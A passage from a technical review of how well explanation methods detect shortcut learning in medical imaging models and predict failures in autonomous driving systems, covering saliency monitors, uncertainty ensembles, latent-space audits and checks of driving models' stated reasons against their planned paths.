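The researchers planted shortcuts in the training images. In one experiment, a model estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and they added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. In others, the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as reliant on a shortcut if adding it to images from other classes changed the prediction to the class paired with it in training more than 85% of the time. In the normal models used for comparison, this happened less than 10% of the time.

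On images that contained the tag, saliency maps from the model that relied on the tag highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. But maps from the normal model also had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map, even though that model ignored the tag. An engineer could therefore have wrongly concluded that the normal model relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

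On images without the tag, the reliant model's maps showed no clear sign of a problem. They differed from the normal model's maps, with similarity below 0.4 for three of the four methods, but a hospital has no shortcut-free copy of its model to compare with.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants knew about the possible shortcuts. The table shows the median rating for the classifier that relied on a shortcut, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

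| Explanation shown | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made uninformed participants more cautious, but their median rating was still 3, the middle of the scale. Only participants who knew about the shortcuts and saw concept scores rejected the model. The experiment used dog photographs, so it is weaker evidence about radiologists, who might notice a strange pattern on an X-ray that a lay person would miss.

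*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. It also relies on comparing explanations from models with and without the shortcut, which can show whether an explanation contains a trace of the shortcut, but not whether someone with a single model would notice it.

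### Counterfactual images

One response to these problems is to rely less on maps and more on altered images. Realistic signs of disease are harder to add by hand than a new marker. Generative models can now produce a counterfactual image, which shows how the same patient's X-ray might have looked with one thing changed.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that adds a named disease to an existing chest X-ray. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six diseases kept in the study, the requested disease was present in 89–99% of cases. The team then added one disease at a time to normal X-rays and ran four existing models on the edited images.

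Adding one disease changed the models' predictions for all the others. Two of the four were foundation models, large models trained on broad collections of images for use in many tasks, but training on more images had not removed the problem. In one of them, ElixrB, the scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when the team added a different disease. The other, Ark+, was the least affected of the four, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 points.

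Those figures probably overstate how much the models rely on shortcuts, because edits meant to add one disease often added an enlarged heart too. For most other diseases, 35–50% of the edited images also showed an enlarged heart, and for fluid in the lungs, 92% did. A model that reported an enlarged heart in these images was therefore often right. Some of the links also make medical sense. For example, pneumonia is common in people with lung cancer.

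Retraining with the edited images gives further evidence that the shortcuts were real. It improved AUROC by 3–19% in internal tests, and by 1–11% for five of the six diseases in external tests. Each edited image had only one added disease, and the retrained model made a smaller error in the opposite direction, tending to underestimate one disease when another was present.

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used a newer generator, RadCF, to detect and reduce a shortcut in a medical classifier. RadCF can, for example, change the direction of the X-ray beam in an image, and is meant to leave the patient unchanged. A separate network used to check these edits detected the intended direction in 99.6% of images, but its result for fluid around the lungs matched the patient's original status in only 72.6%. Some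 of the mismatches may be the checking network's errors. But if an edit also altered signs of disease, an audit could wrongly attribute the resulting change in the classifier's output to the beam direction. Counterfactual images therefore need a control like the random patches in the COVID-19 study.

### Concepts, built-in explanations and large models

Concept tests measure how strongly a model's output depends on a concept the user supplies, such as "hospital tag". In the 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, these tests detected reliance on the tag and the stripes and gave fewer false alarms than saliency maps. They detected reliance on the blur less reliably, and they cannot test for a concept nobody has thought of.

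*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) addresses cues that people can't see. It starts from earlier brain-scan work that compared the saliency maps of a model that detects Alzheimer's disease with those of models that predict sex or race. Where the maps agree, the disease model may be using the same cues as the others. Nobody has to recognise the cue by eye, but someone still has to choose which attributes to compare.

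Some researchers prefer to build models whose explanations are part of the calculation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one such model, HiT, whose explanation maps changed substantially when its weights were scrambled. The experiments used natural images, so they do not show how such a model would perform on medical scans. A model may also rely on a shortcut even if its built-in explanation is perfectly faithful. The explanation would make the shortcut easier to find, but someone would still have to recognise it as one.

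Much of the recent evidence on large medical image models concerns what information they contain. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns that a model may encode a cue without relying on it. It cites work by Zhang in which a classifier could identify the source hospital from the internal features of UNI, a large model for tissue images, with an AUROC of 0.948. An added processing step reduced this to 0.579, while the AUROC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the hospital information was therefore unnecessary for detecting disease, but these results do not show whether a diagnostic model built on UNI would have used it.

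Testing on unseen equipment measures performance more directly. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) treats each scanner in turn as new and also measures how much information about the scanner each model retains, neither of which requires interpreting a heatmap.

Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that are each designed to respond to one cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, a diagnostic model could use that cue as a shortcut. The test found that sharpness and contrast were both available as shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, but found neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The test can rule out only the cues it checks, so a dataset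 that passes for sharpness could still contain markers that act as shortcuts.

### Using the results after deployment

Saliency maps can suggest that a model relies on a shortcut, but only an intervention can confirm it. Once a shortcut is confirmed, the hospital has something specific to monitor. If a model responds to the direction of the X-ray beam, for example, staff can count how many images are taken from each direction and expect problems when the mix changes. This is ordinary input monitoring, but the audit shows why beam direction is worth tracking.

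The hospital can also add the altered images to the fixed probe cases that it reruns after every update. When two images differ only in the marker or the tube, the difference in the model's output measures how much it still relies on that cue. These pairs can't reveal a new shortcut, such as reliance on a mark that only a new scanner leaves.

Monitoring the heat maps themselves is less promising. Chapagai and colleagues found that the amount of heat on the chest changed between hospitals, but whether it rose or fell depended on the disease and the type of network. A change in the maps could prompt an investigation, but it would not show whether the model had become less reliable.

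They recommend using scarce labelled cases to reset thresholds and confidence scores instead. At Stanford, one network's recall for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to under 1% with the threshold chosen at NIH, although it still ranked patients fairly well (AUROC 0.83). A small, correctly labelled local sample would have revealed that failure without any explanation of the model.

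## Predicting driving failures from saliency maps

Heatmaps gave little warning of errors on chest X-rays. They may work better for driving, because a car's camera takes ten or more images a second, so a monitor can track how the heatmaps change as well as what they look like. A simulator can also produce hundreds of failures for testing the monitor.

In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang made an early attempt to predict driving errors from saliency maps. Their driving model, PilotNet, is a neural network that turns a camera image into a steering angle. They made a saliency map for each image and trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error from the map alone. They made the maps with a deliberately undertrained copy of PilotNet so that the second network would have enough mistakes to learn from.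 The table compares the share of errors above five degrees caught by the second network with the share caught by a network that used the camera image.

| Steering angle | From the saliency map | From the camera image |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most on gentle curves and made no difference on the sharpest turns. However, Mohseni and colleagues give no false alarm rates, and a network can catch more errors by raising more alarms. PilotNet had no navigation data, so it had no information about which way to turn at a junction, and its errors were larger on sharper turns. A second network could therefore catch many of the errors just by detecting turns. The team calls its results preliminary.

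### From a map to an alarm

A monitor for unforeseen conditions can't rely on examples of the failures. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) built one that learns only from normal driving. It monitors DAVE-2, a lane-keeping network from Nvidia that takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle of up to 25 degrees left or right.

ThirdEye begins with the gradient of the steering angle f(x) with respect to the image x:

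h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x

Each number in h measures how much the angle would change if one pixel changed slightly. In neural networks these numbers jump around. Take the invented curve f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(100x). It never strays more than 0.01 from a straight line with a slope of 1, but its own slope swings between 0 and 2, so the slope at any single point is misleading. The remedy in *SmoothGrad* (2017) is to add random noise to n copies of the image and average their maps:

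ĥ(x) = (1/n) · Σ h(x + εᵢ)

Each εᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the noise is wide enough to span several of the curve's wiggles, the average slope over 20 noisy copies is typically within about 0.16 of 1.

Stocco and colleagues used 20 noisy copies of each image and set σ to 20% of the range from the darkest to the brightest pixel. This is the top of the 10–20% range that produced sharper maps, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). But this much noise can push pixels beyond the possible brightness values. On a scale from 0 to 255, σ is 51, and half of the noisy copies of a pure white pixel are brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to such values. Snow scenes contain many nearly white pixels, so their maps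 may look unusual partly for this reason. The maps should at least depend on the network, since plain gradients passed the scrambling test described earlier.

ThirdEye then reduces each map to a single score. The team tried three, where P is the number of values in the map:

- The average value: (1/P) · Σ hₚ
- The average change since the previous frame: (1/P) · Σ (hₚ,ₜ − hₚ,ₜ₋₁)
- The reconstruction error: (1/P) · Σ (hₚ − h′ₚ)², where h′ is the map after an autoencoder has compressed it to two numbers and rebuilt it. The autoencoder has practised only on maps from normal driving, so it should rebuild unusual maps badly.

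The reasoning behind the first two scores has gaps. Stocco and colleagues expect a struggling model to produce scattered, fainter maps, which would lower the average, but ThirdEye raises an alarm when the average is high. This could still work if the software scales every map to the same peak brightness, because a scattered map would then have a higher average. In the second formula, as printed, increases and decreases cancel, so the score would be zero if the bright areas moved from the road to the trees at the same strength. The software may use absolute differences instead, since the team later fits the scores to a distribution of only positive values.

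A single odd frame rarely matters to a moving car, so ThirdEye groups the scores into windows of about a second and keeps either the highest score or the mean from each. Keeping the highest worked much better than keeping the mean, raising F3 from 61% to 85% with the change score.

The last step sets the alarm threshold. ThirdEye fits a Gamma distribution, a lopsided curve for positive values, to the window scores from normal driving:

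p(s) = s^(κ−1) · e^(−s/θ) / (Γ(κ) · θ^κ)

The shape κ controls how lopsided the curve is, the scale θ stretches it, and Γ(κ) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. ThirdEye raises an alarm when a score exceeds the 95th percentile of this curve. A fitted curve also lets the operator set a threshold that normal windows would rarely exceed, for example one in 10,000, without having recorded that many windows. The accuracy of such a threshold depends on how well the curve fits at the far end, where there is little or no data to check it.

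The thresholding method comes from SelfOracle, an earlier monitor described in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019). SelfOracle applies an autoencoder to the camera image itself and uses no explanation. In one of the paper's examples, the fitted curve has κ = 15 and θ = 1/392, which gives an average error of 0.038, a 95th percentile of 0.056 and a 99th percentile of 0.065. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, a monitor with one-second windows would give about three false alarms per minute of normal driving.

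### ThirdEye's first test

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in the Udacity simulator, where a virtual car drives around a closed track at 30 mph. They recorded 71 one-lap runs containing 349 failures, counting a failure each time the car left the track. In 51 runs, DAVE-2 drove through rain, snow, fog or changing light that was absent from its training data. In the other 20, versions of DAVE-2 with added faults drove in sunshine. The faults imitated real programming mistakes, such as wrong labels in the training data or a poorly chosen learning rate. These 20 runs produced about two-thirds of the failures.

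The table compares SelfOracle with the version of ThirdEye that scores the change between frames. Each number is the average of the results for warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Test runs | ThirdEye: precision / recall / F3 | SelfOracle: precision / recall / F3 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and light | 30% / 100% / 80% | 23% / 87% / 33% |
| Milder weather | 34% / 96% / 80% | 23% / 98% / 69% |
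| Damaged models | 69% / 100% / 96% | 48% / 74% / 69% |
| Average | 44% / 99% / 85% | 31% / 86% / 57% |

ThirdEye's lead over SelfOracle is probably smaller than the bottom row of the table suggests. The table lists SelfOracle's F3 in extreme weather as 33%, but the precision and recall beside it would give 68%. ThirdEye's figures in the table are consistent. If the 33% is an error, SelfOracle's average should be about 69%, still well below ThirdEye's 85%.

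ThirdEye's F3 barely changed when the warning time increased from one second to three, when the car was still 40 metres from the failure. This may not mean that the monitor detected each failure approaching. A monitor that raised an alarm in every window of a foggy lap would also "predict" every failure on that lap at any distance. The alarms between failures would not count against it, because the team says it measured false alarms on normal sunny laps.

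The original test of SelfOracle was stricter because it counted false alarms in bad conditions as well as normal ones. Stocco and Calzana ran 72 simulations with three driving models on three tracks. The best-scoring autoencoder at the 95% threshold predicted 77% of the failures more than four seconds ahead. It also raised alarms in 12% of the uneventful windows in bad conditions, compared with 5% in normal ones, and only 28% of its alarms in bad conditions came before a failure. Performance remained fairly high even six seconds ahead, but the researchers warn that this may be partly because the disturbances on their tracks never really stopped.

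### A second test with corrected time windows

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared the two monitors again on the existing recordings. Tonella and Stocco had helped build both, so they had no obvious stake in which performed better. The earlier test had treated every 15 frames as one window, but different machines had recorded the runs at different frame rates, so the windows varied in duration (1.5 seconds at ten frames a second, for example). The new study used each run's actual frame rate. Its test set contained 265 failures.

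It also added two monitors that measure the driving model's uncertainty. The more successful one was a deep ensemble, a method from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Engineers train N copies of a network on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and run all of them on every image. The average output is the prediction, and the variance of the outputs measures the uncertainty:

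μ(x) = (1/N) · Σ fₙ(x)

σ²(x) = (1/N) · Σ (fₙ(x) − μ(x))²

Suppose five copies output steering angles of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 5 degrees for a clear road, with an average of 5 and a variance of 0.4. For a snow-covered road, they output −8, 3, 12, 5 and −2 degrees. The average is still a plausible 2 degrees, but the variance is 45. Training constrains each copy's output well only on images like those in the training set. On unfamiliar images, the outputs depend more on each copy's random starting weights, so they differ more.

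The other method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one network. It runs the same image through the network many times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. The best version used 32 runs. The table shows the F3 scores.

| Test runs | ThirdEye | SelfOracle | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and light | 66% | 92% | 71% | 87% | 100% |
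| Milder weather | 47% | 76% | 67% | 89% | 90% |
| Damaged models | 84% | 57% | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Average | 66% | 75% | 76% | 90% | 94% |

SelfOracle overtook ThirdEye because a smaller share of its alarms were false. ThirdEye still caught more failures, with an average recall of 88% against 79%, but its precision fell from 44% in the first test to 24%, while SelfOracle's rose from 31% to 60%. Grewal and colleagues attribute the new scores to the corrected windows, but their choice of thresholds must also have mattered. They tried five thresholds for each monitor and reported the best, which was the 95th percentile for ThirdEye, as before, but the 99th for SelfOracle. The higher threshold removes many of SelfOracle's false alarms. They did not test the two changes separately, so the size of each effect is unknown. The questionable 33% in the first test had also made SelfOracle look worse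 than it was.

Choosing each threshold from the test results somewhat inflates all the scores. This matters more for the ranking of ThirdEye and SelfOracle than for the ensembles, which did well at every level tried.

The ensembles had another possible advantage. For ThirdEye and SelfOracle, the researchers reused the DAVE-2 models from the earlier studies, but an ensemble needs several networks, so they trained new ones and kept only those that could drive several laps without a mistake. They appear to have run these networks on images recorded while another model was driving. If so, the ensemble's disagreement reflected the uncertainty of networks that drove well, not that of the model that was driving. A manufacturer could install such an ensemble in a car as a monitor, but the test does not show how the car would behave if the ensemble did the driving.

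An ensemble can also be confidently wrong, because copies trained on the same data may all learn the same shortcut and make the same mistake. The Udacity tests would not reveal much of this problem, because most of their difficult conditions were visibly different from the training data. They also covered only one task, keeping a car on an empty track in one simulator.

ThirdEye was also slow, taking 105 times as long as the deep ensembles. An ensemble of five needed 2.5 milliseconds per image. If that was the ensemble in the comparison, ThirdEye needed about a quarter of a second, too long to keep up with a camera taking ten images a second. Much of that time goes to SmoothGrad, which runs 20 noisy copies of each image through the network and traces each result back to the pixels. Grewal and colleagues measured these times without a graphics processor, and both methods would run faster on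 the hardware in a modern car.

### Why ThirdEye did better on damaged models

ThirdEye again outperformed SelfOracle on the damaged models, 84% to 57%. These models drove in sunshine on a familiar track, so the camera images looked normal until the car was in trouble. SelfOracle doesn't examine the driving network, so it can't detect a fault inside it. ThirdEye calculates its maps from the faulty network, so a change in the network can change the maps even when the image is ordinary.

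Stocco and colleagues describe a damaged model that missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score spiked a few seconds before the car left the road. SelfOracle's score rose above the threshold only after the car was off the track and the camera showed something unfamiliar. The same pattern appeared across many failures in the second test. SelfOracle caught 82% of the damaged models' failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead, while ThirdEye caught 99% and 91%.

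But ThirdEye may have been detecting that a network was damaged rather than predicting when it would fail. Its threshold came from laps driven by a healthy network. If the damage changed the maps throughout the lap, most windows would raise an alarm, even when the car was driving safely. Stocco and colleagues explain ThirdEye's steady performance in a similar way, suggesting that damaged models are always fairly uncertain, so the signal is present well before the failure.

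A permanent alarm on a faulty model is still useful, because nobody should drive with such a model. But a manufacturer can detect the fault more simply, for example by rerunning a fixed set of probe images after every software update and comparing the steering angles with the previous version's. This check happens before the car is driven and needs no saliency map. To show that ThirdEye can predict when a failure will happen, a test would have to count its alarms on the stretches where a damaged model drove well.

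The ensembles beat ThirdEye even on damaged models, with 93%. If the researchers did use healthy networks on recorded images, those networks had no access to the fault either. They may have disagreed because the damaged model had steered the car into positions that are rare in the training data, such as too close to the edge before a bend. A person would easily notice such a position, but it changes only a small part of the image, so an autoencoder that measures the error over the whole image could miss it.

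### Testing what internal access adds

ThirdEye is appealing because it looks inside the driving model. Several newer monitors do this more directly, by reading the numbers in the network's hidden layers. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (September 2026), Advani, Hogale and Kumar asked whether this access adds anything to what is visible from outside the model.

They studied VAD, a network that takes camera images and plans the car's path for the next three seconds. They used nuScenes, a collection of recordings from real cars, and counted a failure when the planned path was on average more than two metres from the one the human driver took. Their procedure was as follows:

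1. Train a small network to predict failures from 512 numbers in VAD's planning layer.
2. Train another on 24 numbers available outside VAD: the car's state, the navigation command and the six points of the planned path.
3. Train a third on both sets of numbers together.
4. Compare all three on the same new recordings.

The third monitor tests whether the planning layer holds useful information that the other signals lack. If it does, adding the layer should improve the prediction. Comparing only the first two monitors would not show this, because a weaker signal can still contain information that a stronger one lacks.

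The researchers repeated the procedure with other definitions of failure and with a second model, LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes around a car. For LaneSegNet, the outside information was the predicted lanes, including their confidence, length and curvature. The table shows the AUROC of each monitor.

| Failure | Internal numbers | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD: path over 2 m from the driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
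| VAD: over 1 m to one side after 3 seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: heading over 10° from the driver's | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: path within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| VAD: path touches the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| LaneSegNet: lanes over 0.5 m out on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |

The internal numbers predicted failures well, but adding them to the outside information never produced a statistically significant improvement. For LaneSegNet, adding them changed AUROC by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). Combining the scores of two separate monitors instead raised AUROC by 0.007, which was also not statistically significant.

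The comparison may favour the planned path, since most of these failures are defined partly by that path. To address this, Advani and colleagues included nearby road users and the edge of the road. The monitor with outside information received neither the positions of other road users nor the map of the road, yet it did about as well as the internal monitor on nearby road users and better on the edge of the road.

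The result depends on giving the outside monitor all the information it could reasonably have. In a version of the test that also counted collisions as failures, the outside monitor had an AUROC of 0.753 with the car's state and the command, and 0.815 with the planned path and the command. Using the internal numbers gave a higher AUROC of 0.844. The outside monitor exceeded that only when it had the state, the path and the command together, which gave 0.900. Testing just one of the weaker combinations would have led researchers to conclude that looking inside was worthwhile.

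Some of the high scores are also weak evidence that a monitor can predict failures. Heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the navigation command alone scored 0.795. On strongly curved paths, where these errors are most common, every monitor performed close to chance. PilotNet's errors also grew in turns, so the same problem could have affected the monitor that Mohseni's team trained.

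The audit also gives a reason for caution about SelfOracle. The researchers measured how unusual VAD's image features were compared with those from training. This score predicted failures no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.500, and a similar score from VAD's internal overhead view of the scene reached only 0.526. The method differs from SelfOracle's but relies on the same idea that unusual scenes lead to failures. That idea was bound to work fairly well in the Udacity tests, where deliberately added unusual weather caused many of the failures, but real recordings contain many errors in ordinary-looking scenes. Novelty predicted failures better for LaneSegNet, with AUROCs from 0.636 to 0.729.

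### What the audit means for saliency maps

None of the audited monitors used saliency maps, so the audit does not show that the maps are useless. A small network reading one layer might not recover the information in such a map. The audited monitors also learned from thousands of labelled failures, while ThirdEye learns only from normal driving. Not needing labelled failures could be an advantage in conditions where none exist, which the audit did not test separately.

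The audit shows what evidence for a saliency monitor is missing. The two ThirdEye studies compared ThirdEye with monitors that use the camera image or measure the driving model's uncertainty, but not with monitors that use the car's speed, lane position or recent steering commands. A car that is about to leave the road may start to weave, and a CUSUM chart of the steering angle could detect that with almost no extra computation. The decisive experiment would be to build the best possible monitor from those signals, then check whether adding ThirdEye's score catches more failures at the same false alarm rate.

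Two features of the audit limit how far its result applies. First, the car's state is unusually informative in nuScenes. Advani and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple network planned competitive paths on this dataset from the car's own motion alone. On more varied roads, the outside information might be less useful and the internal numbers more useful. Second, VAD did not control the real cars in the recordings, so the audit measures disagreement with a human driver and predicted contact with obstacles or road edges, not crashes that VAD caused.

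### Motion forecasts and heatmaps in newer systems

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) also uses the movement of vehicles to predict failures. It presents Foresee, a tool that looks for near misses in simulated city driving. Foresee projects the car's path forwards, checks whether it comes close to the paths of other road users, and reruns the riskiest moments with small changes, such as replacing another car with a faster model. It exposed 38% more failures than the same kind of search guided by SelfOracle, and found them 1.42 times as fast. Foresee is for testing software before release, so these results do not show how well it would warn a moving car. But they suggest that the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles predict collisions better than how unusual the camera image looks.

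A very simple forecast may not be enough to identify dangerous actions. *Jev with Foresight* (November 2026) uses a trained model to predict what will happen after each action a car might take. On the curved lanes of a simulated roundabout, the model missed 7.5% of the dangerous actions and raised false alarms for 1.1% of the safe ones. A forecast that assumed every vehicle would keep its current speed and direction missed 29% and raised false alarms for 13%. That assumption fails in a roundabout, where every vehicle is turning. This monitor also uses no saliency maps, and it does better because it predicts the other vehicles' movements more accurately.

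*Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes BADAS-2.0, a collision warning system that the dashcam company Nexar trained on real driving videos. This system instead uses saliency maps to show a person where the danger is. Its heatmaps come from attention weights, numbers inside the network that control how strongly it combines information from different parts of the video. ThirdEye's "attention maps" are gradients, unrelated to these weights. BADAS-2.0 already computes the attention weights for its prediction, so the heatmap needs only one pass through the network, while ThirdEye needs 20 forward and 20 backward.

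BADAS-2.0 weights each frame about 1.6 times as much as the one before it, so the frames closest to the alert count most. In the published examples, the heatmaps from two of the smaller versions centre on the expected point of impact, while those from the previous generation are scattered across the scene. A driver glancing at such a map could see which vehicle set off the warning. The collision predictor decides whether to sound the alarm, and the heatmap only helps explain that decision.

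## Reasons stated in words or concepts

A heatmap can show a driver where the danger is, but not how the car should respond. For example, a bright patch over a stopped truck is compatible with steering left, steering right or braking. Some newer driving models also produce a sentence, such as "nudge right due to the stopped truck". This sentence contains claims about both the scene and the manoeuvre, which a monitor can check immediately without a ground-truth label.

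### Reasons given with the action and reasons added afterwards

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and outputs movements. Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model that NVIDIA released in March 2026, is a widely used example. It writes a short reason and then plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026, *Drive the Thoughts*). The component that plans the path has access to both the camera features and the model's internal record of the reason, so the reason can influence the path but does not have to determine it.

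BADAS-Reason, part of Nexar's collision warning system, explains a collision risk after a separate model has predicted it. According to *Beyond the Beep*, the predictor scores the risk and marks the area that its attention weights highlight. A language model then writes one sentence about the hazard and a command of two to four words for the driver. In Nexar's own test on recorded dashcam videos, the command matched the human-written one exactly in 43.6% of cases, up from 12.2% before Nexar trained the language model for the task. Exact matching is a strict test, since "brake now" would not match "brake immediately".

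An explanation written after the score can't have influenced it. At best it is a second reading of the scene, and not a very independent one, because the predictor has already marked the dangerous area. Tests of Alpamayo show that producing the action and the reason together does not eliminate mismatches between them. Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025) argue that it does in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, but they did not test this.

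### Checking the reason against the path

Suppose a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane and the stated reason is "nudge right due to the stopped truck". The reason is plausible. The road bends gently to the right, and the model plans this invented path:

| Time | Path, metres right of straight ahead | Lane centre, metres right of straight ahead | Car's position in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
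| 0 s | 0.0 | 0.0 | Centre |
| 2 s | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 m left |
| 4 s | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 m left |
| 6 s | 3.6 | 4.5 | 0.9 m left |

The car drifts left within the lane, towards the truck, because its path ends 3.6 metres to the right while the lane moves 4.5 metres to the right. A monitor that used only the path's coordinates would accept the plan.

The opposite mistake occurred in tests by Yu and colleagues. The car's stated reason was to nudge left around a rubbish bin, and it did so, moving from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the lane curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, and a monitor without lane information raised a false alarm.

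Their best monitor therefore uses a detailed map. It gives a language model judge the stated reason, the planned path and the path's distance from the lane centre. The judge scores the agreement between the reason and the path from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

The team collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives, and labelled them by hand. The reason was sound in 100 pairs, but in 26 of those the path did not match it. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged the pairs, adding lane information raised the number of mismatches it caught from 18 to 21 and cut its false alarms from 15 to 4.

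Most mismatched plans were safe, but 7 of the 26 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching plans. The table shows how well several monitors identified the unsafe plans, including 15 from a separate set of hazardous scenes. SelfOracle, the camera-image monitor described earlier, and the following-distance rule do not use the stated reason.

| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) | Unsafe plans flagged, hazardous scenes (of 15) |
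|---|---|---|---|
| Reason against path, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Reason against path, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 10 |
| SelfOracle (simpler version) | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Two-second following distance | 4 | 33 | 4 |

This is the best evidence that stated reasons can help to catch errors, although only 7 of the 25 alarms with Claude Opus 5.5 concerned unsafe plans. The two alternatives were also fairly easy to beat. Yu and colleagues call them simple reference points, and they did not test the same judge with the path and the map but without the reason. One of the unsafe plans was a left turn into the kerb, and a monitor with data on where the road ended could catch that without the stated reason.

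Speed is another problem, because Alpamayo makes a new plan ten times a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the other judges, took a median of 3.75 seconds to judge each plan. Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, took about a tenth of a second but raised many more false alarms. Waiting for two alarms in a row raised one small judge's precision from 58% to 88%, but lowered its recall from 88% to 60%.

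The team scored recorded plans, so no alarm changed how the car drove. The other studies of Alpamayo also use simulators or recorded drives, so none shows how such a monitor would perform in everyday traffic.

### Checking the reason against the scene

People judged 50 of the 150 reasons unsound, 43 of them because the images did not support a claim. One reason was to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Reasons for staying in lane were sound in 61 of 75 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for changing lanes.

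The results above leave out eight of the 17 unsafe plans in the full set. These eight came with unsound reasons, and the team excluded them when it tested the monitor. In a car, no person would remove such plans before they reached the monitor.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) automate more of the check in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* Their trained critic model, Pinocchio, checks each link in the chain from camera image to scene description, justification, chosen manoeuvre and path. They used it to reward a driving model during training, not to monitor one on the road. Even if every link holds, this doesn't prove that the stated reason is faithful, because the model could have computed the path in another way.

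Editing the scene gives more direct evidence. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took recorded drives, erased the object a model had cited, and reran the model. They did this for 157 objects cited by Alpamayo 1.5 and 268 cited by two other models. Encouragingly, the new reasons stopped mentioning the erased object.

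The paths did not always follow the stated reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's reason changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same, so at least one of the two reasons must have contradicted it.

### Checking whether the reason is stable

A reason should not change when the input changes in a way that is irrelevant to the decision. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo R1, an earlier version of the model, on images from 1,996 recorded drives, with and without added noise, fog, darkness or glare. They counted a reason as changed if even one word differed.

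The path moved 5.3 times as far when the reason changed as when the reason stayed the same. The reported figures of 21.8 and 4.1 metres combine the movement of all 64 points on the path, and correspond to typical shifts of about 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point.

The model's path can change without getting worse. The heaviest noise changed 53% of the reasons but raised the average distance between the model's path and the human driver's only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. Darkness changed 39% of the reasons and added only 0.05 metres to that distance. Even very mild noise, which had almost no effect on accuracy, changed 18% of the reasons.

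Some of the changes may also have been appropriate, since the reason should change if fog hides the car ahead. Comparing meaning instead of exact wording would not solve this, and it can also rate reasons as similar when they call for different behaviour. One standard similarity measure gave a score above 0.85 to "keep distance to the lead vehicle" and "keep lane since the road is clear".

A car in real fog has no fog-free image of the same scene for comparison. A monitor would have to add a small disturbance to the image and run the model again. This would give it two paths as well as two reasons, so it could directly measure how far the path had moved.

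### Whether the reason affects the action

Other experiments change the reason but not the images. Manalu and colleagues replaced a model's reason with one that called for a different manoeuvre, and subtracted the effect of rewording the original. For Alpamayo 1.5, the new reason shifted the path 14–19% as much as blanking the cameras did. Two other driving models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded more to deleting the reason or replacing it with dots than to changes in its meaning.

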